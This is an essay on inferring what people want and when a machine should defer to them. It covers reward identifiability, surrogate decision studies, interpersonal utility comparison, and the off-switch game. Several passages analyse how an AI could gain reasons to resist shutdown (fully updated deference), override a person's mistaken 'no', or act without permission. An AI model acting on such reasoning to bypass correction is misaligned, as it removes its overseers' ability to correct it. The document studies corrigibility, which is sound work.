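Even if Ann is fully rational, her behavior can be consistent with several reward functions. Every morning she walks to the bus stop. She may want to get to work, or she may just like the walk. You could find out by watching what she does on a day when no buses are running. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for a certain standard model of choice, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. This method wouldn't work for the self-defeating Ann, because she would make mistakes in the second environment too.

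Without such a change, more data may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinite data usually narrow down the possible reward functions but often leave several that fit equally well. Some of the remaining differences are harmless because the rewards lead to the same behavior, but they start to matter when someone uses the inferred rewards to act in new conditions. For example, a machine that inferred that Ann wants to reach the bus stop might drive her there even when the buses have stopped running.

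Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined three standard models of how people choose. None of them guarantees that the inferred rewards will lead to good behavior in a new environment. All three also assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each extra day of delay. If the researcher gets that fraction slightly wrong, the inferred rewards can be badly wrong. These are worst cases, however. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors about her rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

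People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries different kinds of film and gradually settles on the best. If all you know is that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero, you can learn which option is best for her by copying her latest choice. But in general you can't learn how much better it is than the others, or how she ranks the rest.

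You can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes of the right kind. In the model that economists call the logit, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The difference in value between two options is then

value of tea − value of coffee = ln (how often she picks tea / how often she picks coffee)

If Ann picks tea three times as often as coffee, the difference between their values to her is ln 3, or about 1.1. If she never picked coffee, you would know only that she liked tea much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer's estimates of a learner's values improve over time if the learner's choices come to follow this model.

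People may also misjudge their own experiences. Suppose Bo remembers one bad meal in five as a good one. If half the meals at a restaurant are good, he will remember 60% of them as good, and he will choose where to eat exactly as an unbiased person would if 60% of the meals there really were good. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing whether the person is biased like Bo or unbiased. In their simulations, an observer who also saw how the choices turned out could tell the difference, as you could by eating at the restaurant yourself.

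They also show that interfering can reveal confirmation bias, in which someone who already likes a restaurant dismisses the bad meals he has there. If you arrange for every meal to be bad, an unbiased diner soon stops coming, while a strongly biased one returns. In the simulations, 16 bad meals in a row were enough to separate the two types with about 90% reliability, though a real diner would probably give up long before then. The test can fail for fixed biases that don't depend on what the diner already believes. Someone who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one, for example, would react to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased person does. Nobody has tried the method on people, and Biechy and colleagues say researchers should never fabricate outcomes.

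*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two worlds would produce the same record of a person's life but call for different actions, any method that relies only on the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but a direct and reliable statement of what the person wants can.

Saying something is also behavior. The self-defeating Ann would tell you that she loves tea when she doesn't, because she also fails whenever she tries to be honest. Asking people what they want works only because we assume that they know and usually tell the truth.

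### How well people predict each other

When a patient is too ill to decide about her treatment, doctors often ask a relative what she would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how often relatives and other surrogates get this right. The studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as after a severe stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so 68% is unimpressive for people who often know the patient well.

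Surrogates chosen by the patient were no better at predicting the patient's treatment preferences, and neither were those who had already talked with the patient about treatment. Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether communication helps in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), a randomized trial with 401 patients aged 65 or over. Some surrogates read a document in which the patient had set out their wishes or values, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither the document nor the discussion made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate.

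People make these errors partly because they project their own wishes onto others. In a 2001 study, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients' wishes. The obvious remedy is to try harder to see the other person's point of view.

Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested that remedy in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), which reports 25 experiments. They told some participants to take another person's perspective and compared their accuracy with that of participants who were not told to. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy. Most people in a preliminary test expected the instruction to help. It made people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. If anything, accuracy fell slightly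 overall, and people sometimes became more confident.

Only the final experiment tested whether it helps to ask people about their views. Participants who could talk to the other person became more accurate, but those who only imagined the other person's views did not. Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding someone better usually requires new information.

This is hard to reconcile with Ditto's trial, in which new information didn't help, but the tasks were different. People know what they think of a film, but most healthy people have never had to decide whether they would want a feeding tube, and what they say about one illness may be a poor guide to another. A surrogate may also hear what the patient wants and not take it in, a problem a highly capable mind would not have.

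### Predictions by computer

In 2000 William Smucker and colleagues predicted that each elderly patient would want whatever most patients like her wanted, and were right about as often as the surrogates the patients had chosen. This suggests that the surrogates' personal knowledge added little, or that their errors canceled out its benefit. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would make such predictions from facts like a patient's age and sex. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on things the patient had written or said. The better tests of this idea so far concern opinions and everyday choices rather than medical treatment.

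In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model and had the model answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the people themselves. A model given only their basic demographic details did about 71% as well as the people.

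A later test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) modeled individual people from their answers to several hundred earlier questions, then compared the models with the people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only about 0.2, so the models accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. Some of the difference from the earlier result probably comes from the choice of questions. A two-hour interview covers much of what social surveys cover, such as politics and family, but may reveal little about how someone would respond to an unfamiliar product.

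Language models have improved quickly since these tests, and a highly capable mind would presumably do better. But no predictor can reliably match answers that people change from one fortnight to the next unless it can also predict the changes. There may also be nothing yet to predict if a patient has never formed a preference about feeding tubes.

### Adding up Ann and Bo

Even if the mind learns exactly how Ann and Bo rank every outcome, it may still be unable to tell which outcome is better for the two of them together.

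A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers stand for preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning too, using gambles. If Bo would be just as happy to have C for certain as to toss a coin between A and B, then C is halfway between them on his scale. But his choices don't fix where the scale starts or how big its units are. If u represents his preferences, so does

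a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b, in the same way that Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. This makes no difference while we consider only Bo, but it does when we add his numbers to Ann's:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bo, with his numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| New sum | 1 | 1.2 |

The first sum favors A and the second favors B, even though Bo's two sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

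### Robbins and the Brahmin

The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that science could not compare one person's happiness with another's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that this could not be right, since he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he couldn't see how anyone could prove him wrong, because he thought no one can look inside another person's mind to measure their satisfaction. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but he considered this an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding.

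Robbins was complaining about missing evidence. He wrote as if the two men had amounts of satisfaction that one could compare if there were a way to measure them.

### Harsanyi's imagined exchange

The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that we make these comparisons all the time, by imagining ourselves in other people's places. Doing this properly means imagining that you have Bo's tastes and upbringing as well as his circumstances. If you hate opera and Bo loves it, you would ask how much you'd enjoy it if you were like him.

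The perspective-taking experiments suggest that people are bad at this, but Harsanyi's main point was that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is unscientific to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. This is close to Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects, and it would put the burden of proof on the Brahmin. Where people do differ, Harsanyi expected psychologists to discover the causes, so that the differences could be corrected for. He too thought the problem was missing evidence, but he believed we could get it.

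People who imagine the same two lives may prefer different ones, which makes it unclear whose preferences to use when comparing them. You might compare being a monk with a monk's tastes to being a gambler with a gambler's, and prefer the monk's life, while someone else prefers the gambler's. Harsanyi thought that people who knew enough would agree, because the same causes shape everyone's preferences. The philosopher John Broome objected that a cause of a preference is not the same as its object. The monk and the gambler can agree completely about how their upbringings shaped them and still disagree about which life is better.

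### Hausman's rule and what is wrong with it

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), took seriously the economists' view that utility measures only how far a person's preferences are satisfied. On that view, knowing how it feels to be someone is not enough to know their utility, because a person can have a strong preference without any strong feeling.

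Hausman argued that if each person has a best and a worst outcome, there is one defensible way to compare how far their preferences are satisfied. It assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If A and B are the only possible outcomes, and Ann prefers A while Bo prefers B, then A satisfies Ann's preferences exactly as much as B satisfies Bo's.

Hausman didn't recommend using this rule to decide who is better off. Suppose Bo develops a terrible fear of being buried alive, so that his worst outcome becomes far worse. His scale must now include that outcome, so his everyday preferences take up less of it. The rule would then give his wish for B less weight than Ann's wish for A, though he prefers B to A as strongly as before. Hausman concluded that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. In his view, more evidence about what Ann and Bo prefer wouldn't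 tell us who is better off, because that isn't a fact about preference satisfaction.

### Missing evidence or a missing fact

Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist, separated these two complaints in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2003). He compared the problem to one the philosopher W. V. Quine had raised about translation. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought everything the speaker ever did would fit both translations.

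List argued that even the best evidence about people's utilities fits more than one way of comparing them. This underdetermination shows that the comparison has no answer only if we also accept that there is no truth about it beyond what the evidence settles. List thought we could also settle the comparison by adding an assumption, such as a fixed link between utility and something we can observe.

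For instance, you could assume that everyone's choices are equally erratic. If Ann picks A over B three times out of four, and Bo picks B over A nine times out of ten, the logit formula puts her preference at ln 3, or 1.1, and his at ln 9, or 2.2. His is twice as strong, so B wins. But perhaps Bo cares no more than Ann does, and is just less easily distracted. Their choices can't rule this out, so the comparison depends on the assumption, just as explaining Ann's tea depends on normative assumptions.

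Whether a fact is missing seems to depend on what the numbers stand for. If they stand only for Bo's ranking of outcomes and gambles, there is no fact about their size, since doubling them changes nothing in Bo. If they stand for how much he enjoys or suffers something, there may well be a fact, and the evidence for it would be the same kind as for any comparison of experiences. A highly capable mind that examined the brains of the Brahmin and the untouchable could probably find good reason to think that the Brahmin was wrong about happiness. If the Brahmin had instead claimed that his preferences were ten times as large, the mind would need to know what he meant by their size before it could assess the claim.

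## Acting for others when their preferences are uncertain

Suppose a highly capable mind looks after Ann's house and is deciding whether to paint her kitchen yellow. It thinks there is a 60% chance she would like the result, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance she would hate it, which would be worth −12. Both values are on Ann's own scale, so no comparison between people is needed. The mind can paint the kitchen, leave it alone, or tell Ann the plan and let her decide.

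Painting has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

and leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0. If Ann always judges correctly, she will say yes when the paint is worth 10 to her and no when it would cost her 12. Letting her decide is then worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

Ann might judge wrongly, since a color can look very different on a wall from how it looks on a card. If she gets it wrong with probability e, whether or not she would like the yellow, letting her decide is worth

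0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This is more than 1.2 as long as e is below about 0.44, so the mind should let Ann decide even if she is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this reasoning to work out when a machine would let people switch it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it doesn't care about its own survival, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off.

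In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants only what is best for her but doesn't know what the act is worth to her. Let g be the probability that the act helps her times the average benefit if it does, and let b be the probability that it harms her times the average harm. If she judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

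Δ = the smaller of g and b

For the kitchen, g is 6 and b is 4.8, so Δ is 4.8. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could either help or harm, even if it is almost sure the act is good.

The result holds only if her decision depends on what the act is worth to her. If the robot treated the switch as going off at random, waiting would never be better than acting on its own best guess. The model also assumes that asking has no downside and that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

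Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the child can't judge whether it is doing it. For someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, they derived a formula. If the robot's belief about the value of the act is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

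Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the act's value. The robot therefore benefits from waiting when it is very unsure and her approval depends strongly on the act's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

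In the simulations, a robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful plan to propose, so machines shouldn't be made as uncertain as possible.

### A mind that has learned all it can

When the mind would otherwise act, and Ann is equally likely to err in either direction, letting her decide is best as long as

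e < b / (g + b)

Suppose the mind studies Ann's clothes, her old photographs and what she says about other people's kitchens until it is 99% sure she would like the yellow. Then g is 9.9, b is 0.12, and the limit falls from 44% to about 1.2%. If Ann misjudges colors more often than that, the mind does better by painting without asking. If it is certain she would like the yellow, asking can't improve the outcome and will make it worse if she misjudges the color.

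A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them, but it may do better by watching them to learn what they want and then acting by itself. If it expects this to succeed, it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it has finished learning. This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, the Berkeley research center led by Stuart Russell, who also worked on the off-switch game.

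Defenders of Russell's approach reply that this is harmless if the machine learns the truth. If it knows that Ann will love a yellow kitchen, obeying her mistaken "no" would only deprive her of one. The danger is that the machine could be certain and wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It would have a reason to ask us which color we prefer, but not whether we want paperclips.

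Even with more data, a highly capable mind's conclusions about what Ann wants would still depend partly on its starting assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. If those assumptions are wrong, it may treat every objection from Ann as another of her mistakes. The criticism of relying on uncertainty therefore seems right. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction while it is learning, but it doesn't protect us if the machine learns the wrong thing.

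*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that the problem can appear well before a robot is certain what someone wants. A robot called Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like a certain hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking the room is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. That advantage disappears if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, which could happen if Rob mishears her or she is too polite to say no.

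Rob could still listen to Alice, since hearing her answer can't lower his expected result if he is free to ignore it. But if 2% of her answers are misleading, he will book the room whatever she says. Learning from someone is therefore different from deferring to her. Neth adds that the off-switch game appealed partly because designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly. They now have to give the machine the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

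### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one example, an assistant has some code that may delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

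| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So even an assistant with no aims of its own, helping a perfectly rational user, should sometimes act without permission.

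If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, she could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But a partial improvement in what one side knows can instead make the assistant ask less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the user can see her full version number. With that detail, they can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the assistant runs one kind of code without asking.

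A highly capable mind could often solve this by explaining the one fact that mattered, for example that the code would crash the computer. This would be harder if its judgment depended on thousands of small considerations that Ann had no time to hear.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making machines defer to people regardless of what each side knows. A corrigible machine is one that is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The proposal gives the machine separate aims, which include keeping the off switch available and telling the truth. Deferring in this way can lower the average result, since an assistant that always asked about the files would average 1 instead of 1.75. Someone who doubted that the assistant's aims were exactly hers might reasonably accept that loss.

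### Other ways of deciding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's decisions. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

Neth points out that a machine might follow other decision rules. Some give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an extreme version judges each option only by its worst possible result. Leaving Ann's kitchen alone can't turn out worse than 0, but asking her could lead to −12 if she said yes by mistake. A mind using the extreme rule would therefore never let her decide, even if she made only one mistake in a million. Milder versions can also make an agent avoid information because it might be misleading. The same can happen to agents that use a range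 of probabilities instead of a single one.

A highly capable mind would have enough computing power to update correctly, but it might not be certain that it would, because any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that this doubt alone can sometimes make it rational to refuse free information. These cases show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. Neth replies that one failure might be enough if it couldn't be undone.

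### Mill's case for letting people choose

So far, the only reason we've given for asking Ann is that she may know something the mind doesn't. John Stuart Mill gave a broader defense of people's freedom to choose in *On Liberty* (1859). He opposed what we now call paternalism, overriding an adult's choice for her own good.

Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When others interfere, they rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not apply to the person concerned. He limited this argument against interference to adults and to conduct that mainly concerns the person herself. He did not object to advice, warnings or persuasion.

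This is a good argument against interference by neighbors and governments, but a highly capable mind might know more about Ann's interests than she does, which would make Mill's premise false. Still, much of what the mind knew about Ann would come from watching her choose, and it would stop getting that evidence if it made all her decisions for her.

Mill had another argument that doesn't depend on who knows more. He thought people develop judgment and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. He wrote that it matters what people do, but also "what manner of men they are that do it". He therefore thought it would be a great loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses and try cases for us.

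We can extend the kitchen example by supposing that choosing for herself is worth v to Ann. If the mind knows her taste exactly and Ann errs 10% of the time, letting the mind decide is worth 6 on average and letting Ann decide is worth 4.92 + v. If v is more than 1.08, Ann should decide. The value she places on choosing gives even a fully informed mind a reason to defer, which it doesn't have in the off-switch game.

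This reason has limits, however. People may care a great deal about choosing a career and hardly at all about choosing an electricity supplier. And if v is only one benefit among others, a large enough mistake will outweigh it. Many people would say instead that Ann has a right to choose her own kitchen, even if the mind would choose better. On that view, her freedom should not be included in the sum at all.

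### Choices that change the person

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the usual model of a machine assistant, in which a human and a robot share one utility function that only the human knows. But sometimes the human doesn't know the function either.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such cases in her 2014 book on transformative experience. Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned without having them, as seeing red does for Mary. Some also change what you care about, as having a child often does. Paul imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but they now have the tastes of vampires. She argues that you can't make this choice in the ordinary way, by imagining each life and picking the one you would prefer.

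If nearly everyone like you is glad to have had a child, you probably will be too, even if you can't imagine what it is like. A highly capable mind could make such predictions very well from other people's reports. But suppose Bo doesn't want a child now and would be delighted once he had one. The mind would know both facts and still have to decide which of Bo's preferences to satisfy. Weighing his present preference against his later one raises the same problem as weighing his preferences against another person's.

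Counting only the later preference would be dangerous, because the mind could justify almost anything by making people like it afterwards. Neth notes that the off-switch result ignores the possibility that the robot's proposal changes what the human wants, and that a machine might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. But counting only the earlier preference would be too strict, since many children who hate learning to read are later glad that someone taught them.

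Paul suggests asking whether you want to find out who you would become. A mind acting for Bo could ask him this before anything changed, and give him reports from people who had made the choice. This seems better than choosing between his present and future tastes on his behalf, though he might still come to regret his answer.

### Beings that can't answer

A crab can't say whether it minds being boiled, but its behavior provides some evidence. In 2009 the biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs were less likely to abandon a shell after an electric shock if they preferred that kind of shell. This suggests that the crabs were weighing the shock against the shell, which a simple reflex wouldn't do. But as with the octopus, the finding doesn't settle whether they felt anything.

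Jonathan Birch, who described Kate Bainbridge's case, argues that when there is a realistic possibility, based on evidence, that an animal can feel, we should consider precautions in proportion to the risk. A precaution should reduce the risk to an acceptable level without being more burdensome than it reasonably needs to be. For example, stunning a crab before boiling it is a fairly small burden and could prevent severe pain. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate, because the question is partly about values, and scientists have no special authority over those.

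One could instead multiply the credence that crabs feel pain by how bad the pain would be. This requires a number for how bad a crab's pain is compared with ours, which may be even harder to find than a way to compare Ann with Bo. Birch's approach doesn't need an exact number when the precaution is cheap. It is less helpful when precautions are expensive, as they would be if farmers had to protect the insects they now kill to save crops. A panel would then have to make the comparison, even if it never wrote down a number.

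### Steps that can be undone

Asking Ann doesn't help with outcomes that neither she nor the mind has thought of. For instance, the paint might give her headaches, although nobody has heard of a paint that does. The mind could instead paint one wall and let her live with it for a week. If the trial reduced the benefit to her by 1 and she could then judge perfectly, it would be worth 6 − 1, or 5, on the original figures. It would also give unexpected problems time to appear.

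This is a good reason to prefer reversible steps when the mind can't be sure it has thought of everything. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking.

A step that looks reversible may not be. Builders can strip asbestos out of a house, but the diseases it causes may take decades to appear. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a mind waits to learn more about a disease, some patients may die in the meantime.

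### A patient who left no instructions

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious after a severe stroke. She left no instructions, and the surgeons must decide whether to operate. Suppose the figures are the same as for the kitchen, with a 60% chance that the operation is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would leave her worse off by 12.

Letting her decide would be worth 6, so the surgeons should wait if the operation can be delayed and she is likely to wake up. If it can't wait, they could ask a relative to decide. Surrogates in the earlier studies were wrong about 32% of the time, and at that rate the relative's decision is worth 6 − 10.8 × 0.32, or about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for always operating. If a highly capable mind were wrong only 10% of the time, its decision would be worth about 4.9. But if it had started from bad assumptions about her, she couldn't correct it, so it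 should at least explain its prediction to the relative, who might notice what it had missed.

The surgeons and the relative are in the same position as the assistant and the computer user. The surgeons know the likely results of the operation, and the relative knows the patient. They should share what they know, but the surgeons can give the patient oxygen without asking, just as the assistant ran the legacy code without asking. A rule based only on the worst outcome doesn't help, because she might die without the operation or survive it in a condition she would hate, and nobody knows which she would consider worse.

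Mill's arguments have less force here. Nobody can override a choice she isn't making, and her relative doesn't know her interests the way she does. Mill himself thought you may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This supports emergency treatment that almost anyone would want. It supports a risky operation less clearly, since some people would refuse it, but the operation could let her make choices again.

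Even a perfect prediction of what she would have said before the stroke might not settle whether to operate. People who live with serious disabilities often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. She might have refused the operation if asked before the stroke, yet be glad a year later that she had it. This is Paul's problem, but here nobody can ask her whether she wants to find out.

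Birch's approach is clearer about pain. The doctors should give her pain relief during any painful procedure, even if she shows no sign of feeling anything, unless there is a medical reason against it. They can do this without settling whether she is conscious.

When doctors don't know what a patient who can't communicate would want, treatment they can stop later is often the best choice, because death is permanent. They might put her on a ventilator and agree to review the decision in two weeks. Brain surgery, however, may leave her severely disabled but able to breathe without a machine, so the doctors would have no ventilator to switch off if they came to believe she wouldn't have wanted to live this way. If she recovers enough to communicate, they can ask her about further treatment, but she will already be living with the results of the surgery.
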